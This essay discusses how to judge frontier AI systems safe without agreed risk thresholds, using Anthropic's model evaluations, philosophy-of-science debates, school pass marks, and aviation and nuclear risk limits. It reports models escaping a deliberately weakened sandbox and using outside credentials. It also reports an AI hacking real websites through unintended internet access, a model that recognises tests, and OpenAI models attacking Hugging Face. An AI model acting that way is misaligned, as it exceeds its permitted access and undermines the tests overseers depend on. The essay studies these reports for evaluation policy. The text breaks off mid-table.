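# Judging AI systems safe or unsafe when no threshold has been agreed

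## What it means to describe safety and what it means to assess it

Safety evaluation means testing an AI system, usually before release, to find out whether and how it could cause harm. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or knowledge useful for building a biological weapon. Others measure behaviour, such as how often a system lies, helps with a harmful request or steps outside the limits its developers set. Both kinds of test produce a result, often a number, but an evaluator needs a standard to judge whether that result is good enough. For most risks from AI, developers, governments and scientists have not agreed on one. This matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the potential harms include catastrophes.

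### One result, read three ways

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Before release the company tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside. The testers had deliberately weakened this sandbox, and a model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

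The 3.1% is a *description*. It reports what someone measured, how they measured it and how uncertain the result is, but leaves open whether the result is good enough. About 56 of 1,800 scenarios went wrong in an environment built to tempt a model out, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also be higher, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an internal audit in which 43% of transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is an objection to the description, and it would apply even if Anthropic had not judged whether the model was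 safe.

Setting 3.1% beside 39% compares a result with a *reference point*, which is anything an evaluator measures a result against, such as a fixed limit, a human, an earlier model or a past value. The rate is less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's. It differs from Opus 5.5's by only 0.2 percentage points, or three or four scenarios in 1,800, which chance alone could easily produce. Neither comparison shows whether the model is safe, because a model can behave far better than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release, or behave somewhat worse and be harmless.

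Calling a risk "low" is an *assessment*, which compares a result with a reference point to reach a verdict such as safe, acceptable or too risky. The reference point is usually a *threshold*, a level that changes the verdict or triggers some action when a result crosses it. A *risk threshold* is a probability and severity of harm, like aviation regulators' limits on catastrophic failures. A *capability threshold* is something an AI system can do, which evaluators use as a stand-in for risk because they can test for it more directly.

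Anthropic's thresholds are mostly capability thresholds. One of them, CB-1, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. In Anthropic's scheme, crossing it triggers safeguards but does not make a model unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, lists its protections (including classifiers that block requests in real time, access controls and a bug bounty) and then judges the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". The capability threshold determines whether to add protections, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. Deciding that takes an *acceptance criterion*, a rule, fixed before testing, for how much risk the developer or regulator will accept.

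### What stands behind "low"

The verdict on Mythos 5.2 did not start from the sandbox test. As the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out, Anthropic argues the case for each new model as a set of changes to the previous case, and the case in question goes back to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August. There the company took the risk to be the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computation (roughly, processing inside a model that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable) that safeguards fail to prevent. In the breakdown given by thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, this total has three main parts: misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, severe misalignment that is unknown but would show up across a broad range of inputs, and severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in narrow conditions that testing could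 miss. Each part is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic's risk estimate is structured like a quantitative one but uses words instead of numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and the harm from it, if it did exist, "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic combined these judgments, which can't be multiplied as numbers can, into a rating of "very low", then raised it one step to "low". The Mythos 5.1 card attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and adds that Anthropic's arguments probably still supported the lower rating. By thezvi's account of these disclosures, Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its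 AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only in a later review.

The Mythos 5.1 card's criterion for its rating is verbal. In the passage that fixes the rating, Anthropic attaches no probability or quantity of harm to the line between "very low" and "low", or to the line between "low" and a rating that would stop a release. An earlier explanation does not help much, because it defines one adjective by another. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes Anthropic explaining "very low" as the absence of a "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophe. Nobody knows how to measure the quantities involved, and a figure such as one in ten thousand might only have made a guess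 look precise. But without a figure, an outsider cannot work out which result would have led to a different rating.

The history of the rating makes this concrete.

| Model | Scenarios with use of outside credentials or files | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 39% | very low |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 21% | low |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 3.1% | low |

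While the measured rate fell, the rating first worsened and then stayed the same. These results can be consistent, because the sandbox test was one input among many and the incidents were another. But the 3.1% clearly did not determine the rating, and citing it as the reason for "low" connects two statements that Anthropic reached in different ways. The rating was also worded inconsistently. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) originally gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and corrected the summary on 25 June.

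Outside reviewers run into the same difficulty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support an earlier verdict that the risk from automated research was "very low". For the August verdict on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises METR's position as questioning the methodology and affirming that the risk is low. Without an acceptance criterion to check a result against, a reviewer has to judge whether the argument is persuasive and then form a separate opinion about the risk, which is how METR could doubt the method and still accept the conclusion.

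### Criteria first, results second

Established risk management deals with this through the order of its steps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out that order from two documents. ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk in organisations, and it defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so that a risk can even be an opportunity. ISO/IEC Guide 51 deals with safety in particular and defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. Put together, the process runs as follows:

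1. *Planning.* The organisation fixes the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. A safety goal at this stage might be that no single failure shall cause loss of life.
2. *Identification.* It looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the consequences.
3. *Analysis.* It estimates how likely and how severe those consequences are.
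4. *Evaluation.* It compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning stage and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. *Mitigation.* It reduces the risk until it becomes acceptable.

Describing a system's safety is part of analysis, and assessing it is part of evaluation. AI developers can carry out analysis even if planning produced no criterion, and they do a great deal of it. The Mythos 5.1 card, for example, has more than 200 pages. But they can't complete the evaluation, because they have no criterion to compare the risk estimate against. The missing criterion also weakens mitigation, though less obviously. Developers are supposed to keep reducing the risk "until it becomes acceptable", but without a criterion they stop when the safeguards feel sufficient or when the release date arrives.

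Setting a threshold before testing also prevents evaluators from choosing one to fit the results. Suppose Anthropic had committed beforehand to accepting the use of outside credentials or files in at most 5% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would have passed, Sonnet 5.5 would have failed at 5.1%, and anyone could have confirmed this. The 5% might have been a poor choice, but the results could not have influenced it. On the biology and cybersecurity verdicts in the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi asks, "What results would have changed Anthropic's mind?", and finds no answer. Even so, thezvi thinks most of the decisions Anthropic reaches without a stated threshold are good. Experienced people can judge well without a rule, but they have more trouble proving to others that they did.

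### Why there is no agreed target

Ziosi and colleagues treat both how to set criteria and how to decide on acceptance as unsettled for frontier AI. This is partly because existing AI standards date from when systems were narrow. The maker of a medical device can state what it is for, who will use it and where, and then ask how much harm is tolerable in that use. The uses of a general-purpose model can't be specified this way, and what it can do depends on the prompts, tools and products that other people combine with it. Scientific consensus has also lagged behind the technology, and some of the safety practices that developers have adopted fit poorly with established risk management.

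Governments and companies tried to address the lack of agreed thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leading AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They were to publish the thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer tests for severe risks and responds to them. They could express a threshold as a capability, an estimate of risk or in other ways. Separately, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds and make proposals at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

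Most of the large developers kept their Seoul promise in form by publishing frameworks, and they mostly chose capability thresholds. Anthropic's, which are typical, specify what a model must be able to do but not how probable a catastrophe must be to count as intolerable. The August 2026 Risk Report rewords two of them, on automated AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons, and thezvi worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to harm, in which a model replaces scarce human experts. The framework around the thresholds has loosened as well. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the third version of the company's policy as a plan of action that it can change at any time rather than a set of commitments. Nathan Calvin charges that the company gave up its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.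 If he is right, the change affects the part of the Seoul promise that had consequences attached. But a rule that its author may never relax has to be lenient from the start, as thezvi concedes.

Governments have done less to fulfill their promise. The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and governments do not appear to have agreed on any by late 2026. Rules in California and the EU now press large developers to have frameworks, but largely let the developers set the thresholds themselves.

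### Three ways for a threshold to be missing

"No agreed threshold" covers situations that call for different remedies. In some, no threshold exists. This seems to be true of sandbox escapes, which have no recognised rate above which a model should not be released. All five Claude models with published figures would fail a threshold of zero, the obvious candidate, and escaping a sandbox built to be escaped may be weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Someone would have to work out what rate matters and why.

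In other cases, assessors must choose between several reference points. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge. That is far above the human expert average of 0.221, the level at which Anthropic considers a score notable. It is also slightly below the 0.59 scored by the earlier model, Mythos 5, so that comparison shows no increase in capability. Assessors face a similar choice between total risk and marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists, and further testing will not settle it.

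Sometimes a threshold exists but nobody can reliably measure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI research: a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress that is attributable to AI. For Mythos 5.2 the company's point estimate, as thezvi reports it, was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data came out at 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The day after the release, in an update to the prospectus for its share offering, it acknowledged that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The CB-1 threshold is defined in words, and Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes it. The company has therefore assumed that Mythos 5.1 does and applied the safeguards.

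## Deciding whether to give a verdict at all

An evaluator who has a result but no agreed threshold can just describe the result or also judge whether the system is safe. Four questions help them decide which to do.

1. *Does a decision hang on the result?* Anthropic had to release Mythos 5.2 or hold it back, so somebody there had to reach a verdict, with or without a good threshold. A university group that publishes a benchmark score usually has nobody waiting for a yes or no, and it loses little by leaving the verdict out.
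2. *Does anyone with authority own a criterion?* A regulator can decide how much risk the public should bear, and a developer can decide what it will accept in its own product. An outside tester can do neither. It can apply somebody else's criterion, or it can give a conditional assessment, which states the verdict that would follow from each of several candidate thresholds without choosing among them.
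3. *Can the test separate results on either side of the line?* Anthropic's estimate of how far AI had sped up its research came with an interval that straddled the company's own threshold. Such an interval supports "we can't tell" better than it supports either verdict.
4. *What does each kind of wrong verdict cost?* Calling a dangerous model safe could cost lives. Calling a safe model dangerous keeps a useful product from people and, if it happens often, teaches them to ignore the evaluator. The philosopher Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, contrasts emergency rooms, which put up with many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent.

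The reasons for and against giving a verdict can conflict. Anthropic had its own criterion for AI research and had to make a decision, even though its measurement was too imprecise to settle the matter. An outside group with the same data could have reported the interval without giving a verdict.

The arguments behind these questions are older than AI safety. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether a scientist can report evidence without judging it, and educational testers had a similar dispute about pass marks in the 1970s.

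### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid verdicts, or the moral judgements that come with them. Part of a scientist's job is to accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some toxin than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that probability high enough, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way. Outsiders could ask Anthropic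 similar questions about the word "low" in its risk reports.

Three years later Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with most of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave the value judgement to the people who have to act on it.

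Jeffrey's example of a skater shows how the work divides. Let *p* be the probability that the ice will hold, *G* the value of an afternoon's skating and *L* the harm of falling in. Skating is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Jeffrey's skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so *p* is 0.8. If a soaking is as bad as skating is good, the required probability is 0.5, and the skater should go. If a soaking is ten times as bad as skating is good, it rises to about 0.91, and the skater should stay on the bank, even though the ice and the evidence about it are the same. A scientist can supply *p*, but how good the skating is (*G*) and how bad the soaking is (*L*) depend on the skater.

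Jeffrey thought a single verdict on a finding was bound to be wrong for some of the people who would use it. In his example, a tested sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability that the whole batch is clean might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would be too strict for the vet. Similarly, a model's level of skill at finding software vulnerabilities may be fine in a tool for vetted security teams but unacceptable in a model that anyone can download and modify.

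Jeffrey also allowed that a scientist could make a separate decision for each use. His argument therefore counts against calling a model "safe" once and for all, but much less against calling it acceptable for a stated use with stated safeguards.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that determining a probability to be 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.8, which requires a judgement about error, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to carry out, and looked nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

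For AI, the main problem is that nobody has a well-founded value for *p*, the probability that a given model will contribute to a catastrophe, which is why Anthropic uses adjectives instead of numbers. Testers do have rates, such as 3.1% in a rigged sandbox, but a decision-maker can't use them in the skater's formula because they aren't probabilities of harm.

The form of the report matters too. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form their communication must take. On a scale from "very low" to "high", for example, an adviser whose opinion falls between two grades has to round it up or down, and so has to choose which error to risk. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it moved from "very low" to "low".

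### Judgement inside the data

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if scientists can describe the evidence without making the value judgements they mean to leave to others. Douglas denies that they can. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Researchers gave rats different doses, or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three teams re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rate because they disagreed about which borderline growths to count. In one re-examination, seven pathologists settled their differences by majority vote.

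A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while counting them as cancerous may lead to needless expense. An industry-sponsored re-reading of the slides helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. A grader scoring sandbox transcripts faces a similar choice when a model opens a forbidden file, notices the mistake and backs out. Because there are so few failures, a few such cases would change the headline rate.

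One remedy would be to estimate the uncertainty in each of these calls and carry it through to the final figure. Douglas objects that scientists often don't know the error rates. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for rare cancers such as soft-tissue sarcoma, and the size of the error is not well known. Her deeper objection is that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, so the scientist has to decide whether it is good enough, which is Rudner's problem again. Douglas thinks each further layer of estimates also makes the judgement harder for outsiders to see. She doesn't think scientists can avoid the problem by handing over only raw data, since policy makers rarely know enough to interpret it.

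*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid moral judgements by hedging their findings. Rudner assumes that scientists have to accept or reject plain hypotheses, such as "dioxins cause cancer". But they can instead report a range, repeat the analysis under several models and error thresholds, say that they have not been able to rule an outcome out, or make a finding conditional on an assumption. A scientist can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia, which nobody needs a moral judgement to assert. Betz's motive is democratic, since he thinks that elected institutions should set a society's goals and that experts who build their own values into their findings take some of that power for themselves.

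Betz takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge about a variable, from poor understanding to a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. For example, it recommends that an author who knows only the order of magnitude report just that.

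This is good advice, but it doesn't solve the problem. "It is possible that this model could help someone cause a catastrophe" is about as secure as any claim about frontier AI, but it is useless to someone deciding on a release because it is equally true of the model's competitors. A more informative statement is more likely to be wrong, and Rudner's question was how much of that risk to take. Evaluators also can't repeat their analysis under every alternative, since they can only run the scenarios they had time to build. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to find and express every uncertainty, and defends freedom from values as an ideal to approach. Most of his field seems to be moving away from that ideal. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in the philosophy of science towards giving values from outside science more influence in every phase of research.

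In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Betz notes that Douglas has favoured findings conditional on stated values, and that such findings satisfy his own ideal because the scientist no longer asserts the values. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly proposes that policy advisers draw up several packages of measures, each serving different social goals, and name those goals as premises without endorsing them. An AI evaluator can likewise state whether a system counts as safe under each of several thresholds, without endorsing any of them.

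Another objection to description is that the evaluator must still choose what to measure. A lab that tests whether its model helps with biological weapons, but never tests how it affects lonely teenagers, has ranked those harms before collecting any data. Rudner thought arguments from the choice of problem were too weak to show that science itself involves values, because a defender can reply that the choice comes before the science starts. That reply is little help to a public evaluator, because readers see results only for the harms that someone tested and may assume the others are unimportant or under control. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) attacks the arrangement in which neutral experts assess risk and politicians then manage it, calling its freedom from values a façade. A party with money and connections can nearly always find a qualified expert to make a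 respectable technical case for a different method or reading of the data.

I think this complaint is correct, but it is not a reason to give verdicts. A verdict depends on all the value judgements in the description it is based on, and adds a large one about how much harm to accept. The judgements in a description are also easier to check, provided the evaluator publishes the scoring rules and lists the harms it left out. Another team can then score the same transcripts by a different rule, much as the pathologists re-examined the same slides.

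### Pass marks in schools

American schools in the 1970s, much like AI evaluators today, had plenty of test scores but no agreed level that counted as competence. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argued that nobody could set such a level except arbitrarily. Of the experts he talked to, one always required two-thirds of the answers to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", another required 70% and a third 90%, and none considered how hard the questions would be. Yet difficulty varied a great deal even within one narrow skill. On two items that tested whether second-graders could recognise the letters "ir" in a word, 56% picked out "firm" and 88% picked out "girl". A pass mark of eight out of ten would be harder to reach on questions like the first than on questions like the second.

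Expert panels did not solve the problem. Nine judges gave more than 5,000 opinions on what level of national performance would satisfy them. They agreed more often than not, but sometimes their answers covered every available category. Glass thought statistical methods were no better. A statistician can choose the pass mark that minimises a weighted sum of two errors, failing people who should pass and passing people who should fail. The pass mark is still arbitrary, because somebody has to choose the weights and different people will choose different ones.

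Some of Glass's colleagues held that an arbitrary standard was still better than none. He replied that "nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something", and told of a Florida school district that in 1975 adopted a new definition of what was then called mental retardation. The definition required pupils to fall below several cut-offs at once, and few did. That September large numbers of pupils moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them, and after a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule. Glass would have lowered the share of pupils in special classes from 10% to 8% or 7% and watched what happened before deciding what to do next. He wanted schools to judge only whether results were getting better or worse. He admitted that someone would still have to decide how large a decline calls for action, but he thought people would agree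 more readily about changes than about levels.

His point about difficulty applies to AI. How often models break out of a sandbox depends on how tempting the testers make it, so a 5% limit means different things in different sets of scenarios. A fall from 39% to 3.1% is easier to interpret, if the scenarios stayed comparable. His remedy works less well for AI. Nearly everyone is pleased when children read better, but a higher virology score is good for medicine and bad for biosecurity. If an evaluator reports only the change in that score, readers still have to work out whether the change is good.

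The replies to Glass appeared in 1978, and Shepard reviewed them two years later in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*. The most widely adopted reply came from James Popham, who separated two senses of "arbitrary". A pass mark is arbitrary in that it rests on judgement, but it need not be careless or whimsical. In one common procedure, judges picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass, estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly, and add up the estimates. If they estimate 80% for each of ten questions, the pass mark is eight. Nobody can prove that eight is right, but a critic can see how the judges reached it and dispute their estimate for any question.

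Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that flawed standards are better than none. If somebody is going to pass or fail candidates anyway, a valid test with a debatable pass mark will probably lead to better decisions than no test at all. Shepard found this persuasive only if the pass-fail decisions would be made regardless and the benefits outweighed the harm to people whom the test misclassifies. Some people will always be misclassified, because candidates just above and just below the line are practically indistinguishable.

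Her answer therefore depends on what the test is for:

- A teacher deciding whether a pupil is ready for the next topic can use a rough pass mark, because mistakes soon show up in class and are easy to correct.
- A board that licenses doctors can't avoid a pass mark. It should combine the judges' view of what a doctor must know with data on how many candidates would pass, since boards that ignored such data have set standards that failed half a medical school class.
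- Someone evaluating a school programme should do without pass marks. If 10% of pupils fail in reading and 35% fail in mathematics, the difference may come from the teaching or from a stricter standard in mathematics, and the pass rates alone can't show which.

AI testing has rough counterparts to all three. Developers test models during training and can correct many errors before release. A release decision resembles licensing, although a developer often can't reverse a mistaken release, especially after publishing the model's weights. Tracking the progress of the whole field is closest to evaluating a programme. For that purpose, a count of models that crossed their developers' thresholds would not separate what the models can do from how strictly each developer set its thresholds.

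This seems the best way to settle the dispute. Glass is right about tests that no individual decision depends on, and Popham is right where someone has to decide. Neither had to deal with a decision-maker who also sells the product, as is usual in frontier AI.

### Where public bodies stand

The main public bodies that study frontier AI do not certify models as safe. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) set out plans to test advanced models for potential risks before and after deployment. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), the institute intended its evaluations as early warning signs of potential harm and a "supplementary layer of oversight", not as verdicts that a system was "safe" or "unsafe". The institute was not a regulator, and developers would continue to decide what to release.

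That reason concerns authority. The UK AI Security Institute, as it has been called since 2025, also gives a scientific reason: it considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system, meaning to give confident assurance that it is safe. Better science would remove only the scientific reason. Meanwhile, the institute does much of what Glass recommended. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations to describe where the technology is heading.

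Shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, *Safety first?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that the British approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for testing systems in the contexts where they are used, together with each sector's regulators, and for statutory powers in place of voluntary access. These are sensible priorities. Testing in context would meet Jeffrey's objection to all-purpose verdicts, and legal powers would give somebody a criterion to enforce. The proposals support creating an evaluator that can give verdicts more than asking the present one to start giving them.

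The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, comes closer to giving verdicts, but only comparative ones. It works with developers under voluntary agreements and also assesses foreign competitors. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The center ranked the models without deciding what rate would be acceptable. Given its task of assessing foreign competitors, its choice of American models as the reference point was not neutral.

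Scientific panels review the evidence without declaring particular systems safe or unsafe. More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, including where experts disagree, and does not recommend particular policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and asked it for an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's "scientific assessments", as the resolution calls them, survey what researchers know, and the panel has no mandate to pass or fail a model. Both efforts roughly follow the division of labour that Betz admired in the IPCC. They serve many governments with different tolerances for risk, so a single verdict would raise the problem of the doctor and the vet.

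More verdicts would not necessarily bring more clarity. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, the think tank CEPA warned that companies could face overlapping and confusing standards if every government develops its own. For now, the verdicts that affect a model's release come mainly from its developer, and outside reviewers such as METR don't decide whether it is released.

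### When silence reads as approval

Declining to give a verdict can itself mislead people. A developer that is free to release a model will usually do so unless somebody objects. If a government institute tests the model first and publishes only measurements, and the developer then releases it, many people will conclude that the model passed. This is a guess, but a plausible one. The developer can encourage that impression by mentioning the test in its announcement.

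Giving only warnings looks like a way round this. The policy has a sound basis, because danger is often easier to demonstrate than safety. A single successful attack proves that someone can break a safeguard, even if a thousand earlier attacks failed. An evaluator might therefore sometimes be entitled to say "unsafe" but never "safe".

Once an institute has a record of warning people when it finds something alarming, people start to take the absence of a warning as clearance, and the better its record, the stronger that inference. The institute also needs some idea of what is alarming enough to mention, so it has a threshold, possibly one it has never written down.

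A disclaimer that the test results are not a certification helps a little, though readers may skip it. It would help more if the evaluator said before testing which findings would lead it to issue a warning, and afterwards reported whether and how hard it had looked for each. If it can't name such findings, it can say so, and then nobody has grounds for treating the absence of a warning as a pass.

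## Taking a reference point from other industries

An evaluator who has to give a verdict would naturally look first to industries that already have numerical risk thresholds. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan recommend that AI learn from nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, where governments commonly define how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that their products are safe enough. They acknowledge that none of these sectors shares all of AI's key features. How much AI can borrow from them depends on how their thresholds were set. In the best-known cases, people combined a little accident data with several choices.

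### One failure in a billion flight hours

Regulators in the US and Europe expect any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems, meaning one that kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. The limit goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration retraces how the British authorities arrived at it:

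1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million flight hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the total.

As a sum, this is 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

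The accident rate came from experience and the 10% was a rough estimate, but the 100 was hardly even an estimate. In the older guidance *System Design and Analysis*, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities give the same derivation and write that they assumed the figure "arbitrarily". If they had assumed 1,000, the limit would have been one in 10 billion. They also had to decide that the existing accident rate was good enough for new aircraft, and wrote only that it "seems reasonable" not to allow a higher one.

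Dividing the total solved a practical problem. Without the division, nobody could say whether an aircraft met the target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. With it, the engineers working on the hydraulics have a limit of their own. Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
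| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The FAA gives these numbers little weight on their own. It requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A manufacturer that calculates a probability of one in a billion can still fall short if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and a calculated three in a billion can be close enough. The agency also states that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed to meet them and the single-failure rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

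Regulators apply the limit to new kinds of aircraft too. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to use it for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although the figure of 100 failures describes a typical large aircraft. But an air taxi is still an aircraft, and its makers can count its flight hours and test its motors until they break.

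### A thousandth of the risks people already bear

American nuclear regulators took the ordinary risks of life near a plant as their reference point. Congress had told them in 1954 to give the public "adequate protection" without defining the term. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to say more clearly how safe a reactor should be, and in August 1986 it adopted a set of safety goals. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces the goals from the first proposals into use.

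The goals begin with a principle, that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The risk to society should also be no greater than that of generating electricity in competing ways. To judge whether plants meet these goals, the NRC set two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
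- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, which was roughly the American rate, the limit for a reactor is 0.1% of that, or one in 2 million a year. This limits the marginal risk from a reactor, with the risk of everyday life as the baseline.

The accident and cancer rates are facts, but the NRC chose the 0.1%. It reasoned that a fraction so low would give people living nearby no special reason for concern, and added that a plant above it would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The NRC also chose the distance over which to average the risk. An earlier version of the cancer goal averaged it over everyone within 50 miles, which would have understated the risk to the closest neighbours by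 including people at much lower risk. The method also doesn't limit how many technologies may each add their 0.1%, and a thousand of them would double the risk of accidental death.

Nobody can observe a death rate of one in 2 million near a plant, so the agency looked for stand-ins that engineers could calculate. These included a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year on severe core damage and a limit of one in a million on a "large release" of radioactivity. Staff spent several years trying to define a large release, but every definition they tried would have made the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. In 1993 the Commission let them stop trying. The capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are also stand-ins for the underlying risk. They could be too strict or too lax by just as much, and developers have no calculation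 that would show it.

### Britain's three regions

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, uses two risk thresholds instead of one. It set them out in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988, and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Region | Individual risk of death per year | What follows |
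| --- | --- | --- |
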